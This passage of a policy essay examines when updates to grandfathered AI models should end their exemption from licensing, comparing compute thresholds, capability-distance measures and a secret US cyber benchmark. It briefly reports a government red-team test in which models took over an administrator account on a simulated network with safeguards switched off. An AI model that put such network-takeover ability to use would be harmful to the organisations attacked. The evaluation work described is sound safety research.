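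Compute can also be calculated the same way for every firm and in every country. With a capability-based trigger, two governments could test the same model with different tools and reach different answers. They would also have to agree on tests for abilities such as weapons design, and might not want to share the details. With a compute trigger, they would need to agree only on a threshold and on what counts as training.

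These arguments are much weaker if added compute is a poor guide to added capability, and a little post-training can sometimes increase capability a lot.

### The EU's one-third rule

The main working example of a compute trigger for modified models is the one-third rule in the Commission's 2025 guidelines. It applies to downstream modifiers, who change somebody else's model. In principle, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. That principle is partly based on capability, but the Commission's indicator for it is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

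The Commission justifies the one-third threshold by saying it expects a modification of that size to change the model significantly, but it cites no experiment for the figure. It also concedes that few modifications may currently reach a third, and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking. In its questions and answers about the guidelines, it calls one third a "high threshold" that leaves most fine-tuning free of provider duties. So the rule mostly serves to spare small companies, which is a reasonable aim but a different one from catching every large gain in capability.

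For Heron, the one-third threshold is 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. All of the year's updates together add about 9.9 × 10²⁴, or 22%, so an outsider who made the same changes would stay below the threshold.

Outsiders often don't know how much compute the original took, because many developers keep it secret. If an outsider cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed amount:

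- For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is one third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is one third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP.

Heron, at 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would be presumed to have systemic risk. An outsider who knew its training compute could carry out the April update (9 × 10²⁴ FLOP) without becoming a provider. An outsider who didn't know it, and couldn't work it out, would become a provider, because the update is well above the 3.3 × 10²⁴ threshold that would then apply. The developer's secrecy makes the rule stricter for its customers. That may be the right default under uncertainty, but it penalises the customers when it should penalise the developer.

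The new provider's duties also depend on the type of model. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it has to document only the modification and the data used for it. For a model with systemic risk, it takes on the heavier duties as well, including notification. The Commission justifies this on the ground that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large change would affect the risks. A licensing regime could similarly require a narrower review when an outsider makes a limited change.

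### An exempt model updated by its own maker

The Commission originally planned a compute threshold for makers too. Under the April 2025 consultation draft, a maker that trained its own model further created a "distinct model" if the further training used enough compute. The threshold was about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP for the ordinary duties, a third of the 10²² that the draft then used to define a general-purpose model, and about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the systemic-risk duties. A new large pre-training run always created a distinct model.

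Both thresholds were fixed amounts of compute, regardless of the original model's size, and the lower one would have caught almost every update. Heron's February safety update took 10²² FLOP, which is 0.02% of the original total but three times the lower threshold. Under the draft approach, that safety update would have produced a distinct model, which would presumably have had no exemption if released after the cut-off date. April's update would have passed the higher threshold as well.

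The Commission dropped both thresholds for makers in July 2025. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, confirms that the compute threshold now applies only to downstream actors. When a maker trains its own model further, that training is part of the model's lifecycle, however much compute it uses. The Commission formally adopted its guidelines in November, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025).

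The Commission's guidelines explicitly extend the exemption over a model's whole lifecycle. It seems fairly clear from this that a maker keeps its exemption after updating the model, although the Commission gives no worked example and a court could disagree. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act Any Clearer with Respect to GPAI Models?* (2025) is more cautious. It calls the guidelines' answers partial and concludes only that the lifecycle approach would "lend weight to an argument" for this reading.

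Simmons & Simmons therefore got about half of what it had asked for. Makers keep the exemption for modified versions, but outsiders keep it only while they stay below the threshold.

The remaining trigger for makers is a new large pre-training run, which has no numerical threshold. The Commission defines such a run as the foundational one, on a large amount of data, that builds the model's general capabilities. Heron's developer would clearly be making a new model if it started again from random weights, whereas its April update clearly continued the old one. If the developer instead trained the January weights on general data for another 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as much as the original pre-training, the run would look foundational but would also be a later development of an existing model. The guidelines seem to favour treating it as later development, in which case a maker could double a model's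 training compute without losing the exemption.

Later training still counts toward the threshold for systemic risk. Providers must monitor a model's cumulative training compute throughout its lifecycle and notify the Commission if it passes 10²⁵ FLOP. A model that began at 8 × 10²⁴ and received another 3 × 10²⁴ would be presumed to have systemic risk, though it would still be the same model. If it was exempt, its provider would presumably have until August 2027 to meet the resulting duties.

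### California and the other states

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* also reads the definition as covering cumulative compute.

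A developer therefore can't stay outside the Act by training a model to just under the threshold and resuming training later. A model with 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would become a frontier model after a little more than 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of further training. Heron would stay outside, since its total at the end of the year is about 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The Act has a separate provision for models that have already passed the threshold. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). A bill analysis from the California Legislature describes this as a duty to publish before deployment.

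Because SB 53 took effect in January 2026, its reporting rule works much like grandfathering with a trigger. A frontier model deployed in 2025 needed no report, but a substantially modified version of it does. The Act sets no numerical threshold for "substantially". Instead, large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough. That is tolerable when a modified model needs only a report on a website. If it needed a full licence, with months of delay, each developer would have a strong reason to define the term narrowly.

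California also has an older law on disclosing training data. According to the digest in the California Legislature's *SB 53*, the older law covers generative AI released since 1 January 2022 and requires new documentation for each substantial modification. It defines a substantial modification as an update that materially changes functionality or performance, including through retraining or fine-tuning. This definition depends on the update's effect, so it is closer to a capability-based trigger than to SB 53's FLOP count.

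New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, combined with a minimum compute cost. Amendments in 2026 brought the act close to California's law, and it now appears to include both the cumulative count and the report on substantially modified models. Whether later training can bring an existing model under Illinois's law also depends on whether the statute includes both provisions. The model at 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would eventually cross the threshold in a state that counts later training, but never in a state that counts only the original run.

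### A share of the original or a fixed amount

The EU rule for outsiders sets its threshold as a share of the original model's compute, whereas the withdrawn draft rule for makers set an absolute threshold. The choice matters most when models differ greatly in size.

A common rule of thumb for language models is that training compute is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. On that basis, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might have 50 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens of training text, and one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP might have ten times as many of each.

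| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Original training compute | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Relative threshold (one third) | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| New text needed to reach it | 1.1 trillion tokens | 11 trillion tokens |
| Absolute threshold | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Share of the original compute | 330% | 3.3% |
| New text needed to reach it | 11 trillion tokens | 1.1 trillion tokens |

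The Commission defends the relative version as equal treatment for models with different numbers of parameters. Training on a given text costs more compute on a larger model, so a fixed threshold would catch its modifiers sooner. The arithmetic supports this. If N is the number of parameters, adding text D₂ to a model that learned from text D₁ increases its compute by the share

(6 × N × D₂) / (6 × N × D₁) = D₂ / D₁.

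Under a relative threshold, the number of parameters cancels out, leaving the ratio of new text to old. But larger models have usually been trained on more text. The same 500 billion new tokens would add 15% to the smaller model's training text and only 1.5% to the larger one's. The threshold therefore gives the developers of the largest models the most room. Before reaching one third, they could use 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP on an update, 33 times the compute used to train the smaller model.

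Whether that is a mistake depends on how capability grows. In pre-training, each doubling of compute tends to bring a roughly similar improvement. This favours a relative threshold, because adding a third more compute should improve both models by about as much. But the safety concern is mainly what the larger model can do after the extra training. A modest improvement to one of the most capable models may produce abilities that no regulator has assessed, whereas the smaller model could improve a lot and still be less capable than models that already hold a licence.

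An absolute threshold places the burden on the most capable models and doesn't require the outsider to know the original compute. But it also catches trivial changes to very large models. With a threshold of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, updating the larger model's factual knowledge could easily end its exemption. An absolute threshold on the model's total compute, like California's, avoids this problem for smaller models but treats all updates alike once a model has passed it. A model at 10²⁶ FLOP is already at California's limit, so any later update puts it over.

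A licensing regime could combine relative and absolute thresholds, ending the exemption only if an update adds more than a set share and the total passes a set amount. This would keep the smaller model exempt, which seems right if the regime is meant for the most dangerous systems. The larger model would still get a generous allowance from the relative threshold, unless the share was set far below one third.

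### A separate cap on post-training

All of these rules count pre-training and post-training FLOP equally. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, proposed a lower limit for post-training. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would be allowed under supervision.

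The draft mainly restricts new training and appears to leave existing models in use, including those whose original training far exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP. The separate cap matters most for these models. With only the general limit, a developer could keep giving an old frontier model post-training runs just below 10²⁴ FLOP, which might be enough to make it considerably more capable. The separate cap allows only a tenth as much compute.

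Heron shows how much stricter this is than the EU's approach. February's safety update, at 10²² FLOP, would fit under the cap. July's reinforcement learning on programming problems, at 9 × 10²³ FLOP, would be nine times the cap, even though it adds only 2% to Heron's training compute. The EU's one-third rule would apply only to an update more than sixteen times larger than July's. April's further pre-training would also be illegal, because it exceeds the general limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

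MIRI's figures are limits in a proposed ban, so they are probably too low to copy directly into a licensing regime. Licensing is milder than prohibition, but requiring a licence for every moderately large batch of safety training would still be excessive. A licensing regime could more easily borrow the idea of a lower threshold for post-training. This would cover the July update without covering every refresh of the same size on general text, provided that regulators could distinguish the two kinds of training. Regulators would also need to count compute cumulatively across runs, or a developer could split a large update into several small ones.

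MIRI's cap of 10²³ FLOP is 10% of the original compute of the smaller model in the table and 0.1% of the larger one's. Because the cap is absolute, the bigger the existing model, the smaller the relative change its developer may make. This fits a treaty meant to stop progress at the frontier, but it is a less natural choice for a regime meant only to identify when an old model has become a new one.

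### Changes to the architecture

A trigger could also be based on changes to a model's architecture, even if they took little compute. These might include adding parameters, layers or a new modality (a kind of input or output, such as images or speech), or assembling a new model from old weights. The argument for using such changes is that they are discrete events that the developer's engineers would almost certainly know about.

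An added modality is probably the most convincing example. Suppose Heron's developer attaches a component that converts images into a form the network can process. The component might be 1% of Heron's size and take little compute to train, but it lets Heron read screenshots and laboratory photographs, which it couldn't do at all before. The change is similar to a plant starting to emit a new pollutant.

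Parameter and layer counts work less well as triggers. A common technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights alone and trains small extra matrices beside them, often adding less than 1% to the parameter count. If any added parameter ended the exemption, much ordinary fine-tuning would end it. A higher threshold would be a poor guide to capability. The developer could duplicate half of Heron's layers, adding about 50% to its parameters without making it more capable. The developer could also make Heron much more useful for legal or scientific work by changing how it handles long documents, with no increase in parameters.

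Architectural change has no simple numerical measure, because there is no natural scale for comparing an extra layer, a new image component and a different way of handling long documents. Counting added parameters would not solve this, since a harmless change can add many and an important one can add none. A regulator would have to list the qualifying changes and update the list as engineers invented new ones.

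Recital 98 of the EU's AI Act uses parameter counts to judge how general a model is, not whether it is among the most advanced. It treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as having significant generality. When a provider argues that its model isn't among the most advanced, the Commission strongly advises it to supply details such as the architecture, the number of parameters and the modalities. Architecture therefore serves as evidence about a model's capability but has no threshold of its own.

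The existing trigger closest to one based on architecture is the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's test for "significant changes" in the design of high-risk systems. The test is broader than architecture because a system's design includes the software around the model, and it also has no numerical threshold. For general-purpose models, neither the EU guidelines nor SB 53 makes a change in architecture a trigger by itself.

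A compute count most needs adjusting when a developer builds a new model from old weights. A developer can sometimes merge two models of the same design by averaging their weights, which takes almost no compute. Suppose Heron's developer merges it with an unlicensed sister model that the developer trained after the regime began, using 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If only the compute used for averaging counts, Heron has barely changed. The Commission's method for cumulative compute handles this better because it includes the training of all the merged weights, which would raise Heron's total from 4.5 × 10²⁵ to 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

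But a higher compute total doesn't settle whether the merged model is exempt. The model comes from two large pre-training runs, one before the cut-off and one after, and the EU guidelines don't specify which of them starts its lifecycle. A licensing regime could close this gap with a rule about descent, under which a model keeps its exemption only if all of its weights come from exempt models or from permitted updates to them. This would end the merged model's exemption without a FLOP threshold or a capability test. It wouldn't cover the duplicated layers or the new image component, which would need a different rule.

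## The case for triggers based on measured capability

Regulators want to license advanced AI models because of what the models might be able to do, such as breaking into a hospital's network or helping someone make a pathogen. Training compute matters to them only as a sign of those abilities, so if they can measure the abilities directly, it seems odd to measure compute instead. For Heron, a capability-based trigger would end the exemption after July's small programming update but not after April's much larger refresh.

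A trigger based on measured capability also doesn't require the regulator to keep updating a list of techniques, because for any change it only has to determine whether the model can now do more.

Compute thresholds also loosen over time. Developers keep finding ways to get the same improvement from less compute, so a fixed threshold, such as 10%, permits a larger gain each year. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, AI governance consultant De Mooy (2026) treats a compute figure as a screen and not as a definition of risk, partly for this reason. De Mooy adds that developers can plan their runs to stay under the threshold, or bypass it with post-training that uses little compute.

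The main drawback of these triggers is that testing comes after training. A developer can test saved copies of a model during a long training run, which shortens the delay but doesn't remove it. A regulator also needs a numerical measure of how much more capable a model has become.

### A distance between two versions

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published an outside study that tries to supply such a number. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) consider when a modified model should count as a new one under the EU's AI Act. They look only at changes in behaviour, which they regard as one relevant factor among several. The study gives its authors' views and doesn't bind the Commission.

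Their preferred method scores the original and the modified model in four broad domains and then calculates how far apart the two sets of scores are. The domains come from a companion study, Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, which drew up 14 cognitive abilities, partly from psychological theories of human intelligence, and cut them to four to spare developers work:

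- attention and search
- comprehension and compositional expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

Testers rate how much of an ability each test question demands. A model's level in a domain depends on how its success rate changes as the questions get harder, so a model that still succeeds on demanding reasoning questions gets a high reasoning level. Because the levels refer to question difficulty, they depend less than a percentage score does on which benchmark the testers picked.

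If the original model's levels are o₁ to o₄ and the modified model's are a₁ to a₄, Pacchiardi and colleagues consider two main ways to calculate the distance. The L1 distance adds up the changes in all the domains:

d₁ = |o₁ − a₁| + |o₂ − a₂| + |o₃ − a₃| + |o₄ − a₄|

The L∞ distance (L-infinity) is the largest single change:

d∞ = max(|o₁ − a₁|, |o₂ − a₂|, |o₃ − a₃|, |o₄ − a₄|)

The proposal uses L1 distance because it accounts for every domain and is additive. If two successive updates improve different domains, or push the same domain in the same direction, the distance from the original model to the final one equals the sum of the two steps. Neither L∞ nor ordinary straight-line distance has this property.

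Suppose an exempt model starts at level 3 in every domain, and its developer makes three updates, each raising the model's level in a different domain by 0.4. The regulator has set the threshold at a distance of 1.0.

| Version | Levels | L1 distance from the version before | L1 distance from the original | L∞ distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 3, 3, 3) | – | – | – |
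| After first update | (3.4, 3, 3, 3) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| After second update | (3.4, 3.4, 3, 3) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| After third update | (3.4, 3.4, 3.4, 3) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

If the regulator compares each version with the one before, no update ever reaches 1.0, and the developer can keep improving the model in small steps indefinitely. Measured from the original, the distance reaches 1.2 at the third update, which ends the exemption. The baseline therefore has to be the original exempt version. Resetting it after every approved update would inadvertently end cumulative counting.

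The L∞ distance stays at 0.4 throughout, because no single domain moved by more than that. It would reach 1.2 only if all three updates had raised the same domain. L∞ never exceeds L1, so at the same threshold it catches no change that L1 misses. It could still be useful with a lower threshold, since a regulator might worry more about a gain of 0.7 in reasoning alone than about small gains in every domain.

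The sizes of individual updates do not add up to the total change in capability when the updates have opposite effects. If one update raises reasoning by 0.4 and the next lowers it by 0.4, the steps sum to 0.8, but the model is back where it began and its distance from the original is zero. Zero is the better measure for licensing, so the regulator should test the current version against the stored original instead of adding up past steps.

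### Counting gains only

A distance treats losses the same as gains. Suppose a developer prunes a model, deleting less important weights so that it takes less compute to run. If its score in every domain drops from 3 to 2.7, the L1 distance is also 1.2, and the model would lose its exemption under the rule above because it got worse.

Counting lost capabilities makes sense for the question Pacchiardi and colleagues asked, because a much weaker model may well be a different model, and whoever builds on it needs to know. But licensing is meant to catch new dangers. Pacchiardi and colleagues also point out that adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them, so a distance that counts losses would end exemptions for many cheap and harmless changes. One such change is making a model forget what it knows about chemical or biological weapons, which regulators presumably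 want developers to do.

A licensing rule could count only the increases:

gain = max(0, a₁ − o₁) + max(0, a₂ − o₂) + max(0, a₃ − o₃) + max(0, a₄ − o₄)

If only gains count, the pruned model scores zero. A model that gains 0.6 in reasoning and loses 0.6 in comprehension has an L1 distance of 1.2 but a gain of 0.6. The developer can't use the loss to cancel the gain. For the three updates in the table, the gain equals the L1 distance, so cumulative counting still works.

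The formula also gives a step from level 1 to level 2 the same weight as a step from level 4 to level 5. This is harmless when deciding whether two models are the same. But the step from level 4 to level 5 probably matters far more for safety, so a regulator might want to count gains only above a certain level.

### No threshold, and what needs no test

Pacchiardi and colleagues don't propose a threshold. They call setting one mostly a policy choice, and they had no data on how many modified models would count as new under each possible threshold. They also deny that there is any objective point at which a changed model becomes a different one.

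The 1.0 in the example is therefore invented, and a real regulator would have to choose a number with very little evidence. The regulator could start by scoring pairs of models that most experts agree differ only slightly, such as a model before and after a minor refresh, and pairs they agree differ substantially, such as two successive flagship models, then set the threshold between the two sets of scores. The threshold would also have to be large enough that chance variation between two tests of the same model doesn't exceed it.

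Some changes wouldn't need testing. Pacchiardi and colleagues list three that cannot substantially alter a model's behaviour: storing it in a different file format, running it on different chips that give the same output, and calculating the same results with faster algorithms. A licensing rule could exempt these, much as the Clean Air Act's regulations exempt a change of ownership. The list doesn't include storing weights at lower precision, as Heron's December update did. That changes the calculation slightly, so a developer would have to test it. But it usually makes a model a little worse, so it would almost always pass under a gains-only rule.

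Everything else requires a fresh evaluation, which Pacchiardi and colleagues call "moderately burdensome". Developers could reuse some of the results, because the companion study proposes the same tests for deciding whether a model counts as general-purpose. As a cheaper alternative, Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest predicting the change from facts about the update, such as its compute, its cost or the data it used. They say experiments would first have to show that these facts predict the measured change, and they outline such experiments but don't run them. They also doubt that developers will soon be able to predict the most that a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model. Under a capability-based trigger, a developer therefore often won't know whether an update ends a model's exemption until it has paid for the training.

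### Comparing answers one by one

The second measure in the study compares the two versions' answers to individual questions. It is called Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement, or CAPA, and Goel and colleagues introduced it in 2025 to compare pairs of language models. Testers give both versions the same multiple-choice questions and record the probability that each version assigns to each option. CAPA is then

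κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Testers calculate the observed agreement by multiplying the two versions' probabilities for each option, adding up the products for each question, and averaging over all questions. The expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same average accuracy would reach by chance. A CAPA of 1 means the versions always choose the same option with certainty, and 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would. Under this method, a modified model counts as new if its CAPA with the original falls below a threshold, which the study again leaves policymakers to set.

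If an original model and its update each answer 100 four-option questions, always with complete certainty, they might each get 80 right. Suppose they are both right on 70 questions and give the same wrong answer on 6, so their observed agreement is 0.76. Unrelated models with this accuracy would both be right 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time and make the same mistake 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓ ≈ 1.3% of the time, so the expected agreement is about 0.653. CAPA is then (0.76 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.31. An update can therefore match the original's score but differ substantially in which questions it gets right and which wrong answers it gives.

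The reverse can also happen. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe an updated model that answers exactly as before up to a certain difficulty level, then does far better on the next. Most of its answers match the original's, so CAPA may change little even though the capability profile shows a real gain.

A more basic problem for licensing is that CAPA gives the same result whichever of the two versions is better, so testers can't make it count only improvements. The evidence that it matters in practice comes from cases where one model grades another's answers or learns from its labels, which is a rather different question from whether a model has become dangerous. CAPA also works best with multiple-choice questions and access to the model's probabilities, and neither suits testing an ability like the one Heron showed in October, when it began to work through day-long jobs alone. CAPA is probably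 more useful as a quick warning. If a developer describes an update as a small bug fix but CAPA comes out at 0.31, the regulator has a reason to look more closely.

### General ability or specific dangers

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles to CAPA mainly because general-purpose models are, by definition, good at many things, and profiles measure changes across a large set of tasks. They acknowledge that profiles are unsuitable if a modification improved the model at only a few specific tasks.

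A safety regulator may care about a few specific tasks. A developer could train a model to design pathogens, or to break into one common type of server, while barely raising its capability levels in four broad domains. Another model could become somewhat better at reasoning in general and lose its exemption without posing any identifiable new danger.

The alternative is to measure dangerous abilities directly. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, does this with simulated computer networks. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, December 2026) describes a network the institute built for a fictional research company, with modern defences and no deliberately planted way in. The institute connected each model to the network without passwords and told it to take over the administrator account in the research division. OpenAI's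 GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The test conditions favored the models. The institute had turned off their safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a misconfigured router gave them an easier start than intended. These conditions weaken any claim about what the models could do on real companies' networks. They matter less for comparing models, because a regulator deciding whether to end an exemption mainly needs to know whether a new version can do something its predecessor can't.

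The result also shows that pass-or-fail tests can miss improvements. If GPT-6 Astra were an exempt model and GPT-6.2 Astra an update to it, the test would show no gain, since both always succeed. Yet a typical successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore attempt about two and a half times as many break-ins. A trigger based on dangerous abilities would have to account for cost and time as well as success, or use tests hard enough that current models still fail some of them.

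Regulators also have to choose whether to base the trigger on a model's level of capability or on its gains. A rule could end the exemption when a model first crosses a fixed line, such as being able to take over a network of a certain difficulty. This is simple, but it misses an exempt model that was already over the line when the regime began and then gets much better. A rule based on gains covers that model, but it may also end the exemption of a weak model that improves a lot and is still harmless. It seems best to count only gains above the line.

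Lists of dangers are also incomplete, so a regulator that tests only for cyber attacks and biological weapons will miss a model that becomes very good at manipulating people, or at something nobody has thought to test. Broad profiles offer some protection, because a large jump in general ability makes unexpected dangers more likely. A sensible rule would probably use dangerous abilities as the main trigger and a large general gain as a reason to run more dangerous-ability tests. Using both would cost more than using either alone, though much of the cost is in setting up the tests the first time.

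Both kinds of test miss updates that make a model more willing to help with harm without making it more capable. Suppose Heron's developer reversed February's training, so that Heron again wrote malicious software on request. Testers who had switched off its safeguards would find the same abilities as before. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention adding a "propensity profile", which would record what a model tends to do as well as what it can do, but they leave this for future work. Until someone develops it, a licensing rule would need a separate condition covering the removal of safeguards.

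### A secret benchmark in the United States

The United States already has a review based on one dangerous ability, finding and exploiting serious software flaws. President Trump established it through Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, after companies had developed models that could do this on their own. A 2023 federal order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, had instead used a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

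The new order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified process for benchmarking advanced cyber abilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency, the US agency for electronic intelligence, decides which models are covered. A law firm's summary on Mondaq calls this "final authority". The order applies only to cyber abilities, so it would not cover a model that became dangerous in biology alone.

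Review is officially voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part or officials draw the criteria narrowly.

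In practice, refusing may be difficult. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps are effectively licensing. The centre is an advocacy group that criticises the administration, though the lawyers on Mondaq also thought that participation might become nearly mandatory.

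A White House official confirmed in early August that the framework for these reviews was complete but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that even Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing that month. Smaller firms are worse off. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted in September that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published. The group Protect Democracy sued for records and obtained 132 pages, but these revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The framework was still unpublished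 in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that outsiders didn't know, among other things, which models it covers.

Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed public test of hacking ability would help attackers and let developers train for it. But a developer can't tell whether an update will cross a secret threshold, so secrecy removes the predictability that makes compute thresholds attractive. De Mooy proposes publishing the kinds of ability that trigger a review and the standard of evidence, while keeping the tests themselves classified. US export controls have long combined public limits, such as the key length of encryption software, with confidential methods of assessment. If the categories were published, Heron's developer still wouldn't know the model's score in advance, but it would know in June that programming training is the kind of update to ask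 about.

The order barely addresses changed versions of existing models. Its phrase "under development" could cover unreleased updates or only wholly new models. GPT-5.6 went through review although its number suggests a further step in an existing series, so the process can evidently cover new numbered versions. Nobody outside the process can say whether a smaller update released under the same name would need another review, or whether a model that once scored below the threshold must be tested again. The export controls on Anthropic's models show that the government will act against models already on the market, but it imposed them under separate powers and without announcing any trigger.

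The framework reportedly also exempts open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, cite three unnamed people familiar with the policy and note that open models don't yet match the best closed ones. If that gap is the reason for the exemption, the exemption isn't needed, because a capability threshold already lets weaker models through. It makes a difference only once an open model crosses the threshold. Such a model would arguably need review more than a closed one, since the developer can't withdraw the weights after people have copied them, and anyone can train them further.

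### Whether gains from a scaffold should count

Heron's October update changed only its scaffold. Pacchiardi and colleagues class scaffolds, tools and better prompts as techniques that may improve a model's performance but don't directly modify it. On that view, the update did not make Heron a new model. But Burden and colleagues argue that assessors should also examine the components around a model, because those components influence what it can do. Both studies leave open how much such components should count.

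The choice of scaffold affects even a rule that tries to measure the model alone. Suppose testers have a set of hard security tasks and run Heron's January and October weights in both the old and the new scaffold, with these invented results:

| Tasks solved | January scaffold | October scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| January weights | 20% | 30% |
| October weights | 40% | 70% |

Tested in the January scaffold, the weights have improved by 20 points since the exemption began. Tested in the October scaffold, they have improved by 40 points, because the new tools let Heron make much better use of what it learned in July. If the threshold is 30 points, Heron passes in July, when only the old scaffold exists, and fails in October with the same weights. Comparing the products as sold in January and October gives a gain of 50 points. The rule therefore has to specify the scaffold. The best one available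 at the time of the test seems the right choice, because an outdated scaffold hides real improvements in the weights.

The argument for also counting the scaffold's own contribution is the same as for capability triggers in general: victims of an attack don't care whether the attacker's new ability came from training or from tools. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk", and that the real unit of risk is increasingly the whole system of model, tools and autonomy. The company is a defence contractor that wants governments to spend more on AI defence, so it has an interest in a large estimate. But the UK institute also noted that better scaffolding could have improved its results, and De Mooy wants reviews to cover whole systems of models and tools, not just the weights.

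However, anybody can write a scaffold. If a volunteer publishes a better one, every exempt model that works with it may gain ability overnight. A rule that counted such gains would end many exemptions at once, even though the models' developers had done nothing. The Clean Air Act's regulations avoid a similar result by letting owners exclude emissions caused by growth in demand unrelated to their own project.

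The fairest rule is probably to count only scaffolds that the developer supplies. October's new tools would then count against Heron, just as a change in how a plant operates counts under the Clean Air Act, but a stranger's free software would not. Because that software exposes the public to the same attack, a licensing regime could also require developers to retest exempt models in the best public scaffold every six months or so. If a retest found a new danger, the regulator could require specific precautions, such as monitoring for misuse, and the developer would keep its exemption from the full licence.

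## The case for using both triggers together

Compute triggers give early notice and capability tests measure the gain itself, so a licensing regime could combine the two. There are at least four ways to do it:

- Require both conditions. The exemption ends only if an update adds more than a set amount of compute and also produces more than a set gain.
- Accept either condition. The exemption ends if an update crosses one threshold or the other.
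- Use compute as a filter. If an update crosses the compute threshold, someone has to test the model, and only the test result can end the exemption.
- Set a fixed expiry date. The exemption ends on that day whatever the developer has or hasn't done to the model. A date can replace the triggers or back them up.

### Both conditions or either one

Requiring both triggers before the exemption ends reduces false alarms, in which a harmless change ends the exemption, but increases misses, in which a model that has become much more capable keeps it. Letting either trigger end the exemption has the opposite effect.

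Suppose developers make 220 updates to exempt models in a year, of which 20 are dangerous. A compute trigger catches 8 of the dangerous updates and also fires on 40 of the 200 harmless ones. A capability test catches 15 of the dangerous updates and fires on 10 of the harmless ones. If the two err independently, a rule that requires both to fire catches 0.4 × 0.75 × 20 = 6 dangerous updates, with 0.2 × 0.05 × 200 = 2 false alarms. A rule that requires only one to fire catches 8 + 15 − 6 = 17, with 40 + 10 − 2 = 48 false alarms.

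These numbers are invented, and real errors would probably overlap somewhat. Whatever the numbers, requiring both conditions can't catch more than the weaker trigger catches alone, and accepting either one causes at least as many false alarms as the noisier trigger does alone.

Requiring both triggers would give developers a safe harbour. A developer that stayed below the compute threshold would know its model was still exempt, whatever a capability test might find. If either trigger alone could end the exemption, the developer would not know this until the test was over.

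The Clean Air Act also requires two conditions, but the first covers changes of any size unless they are excluded, for example as routine. A regime that copied the Act's structure but used a threshold of one third added compute would miss many more changes than the Act does.

### Compute as a first filter

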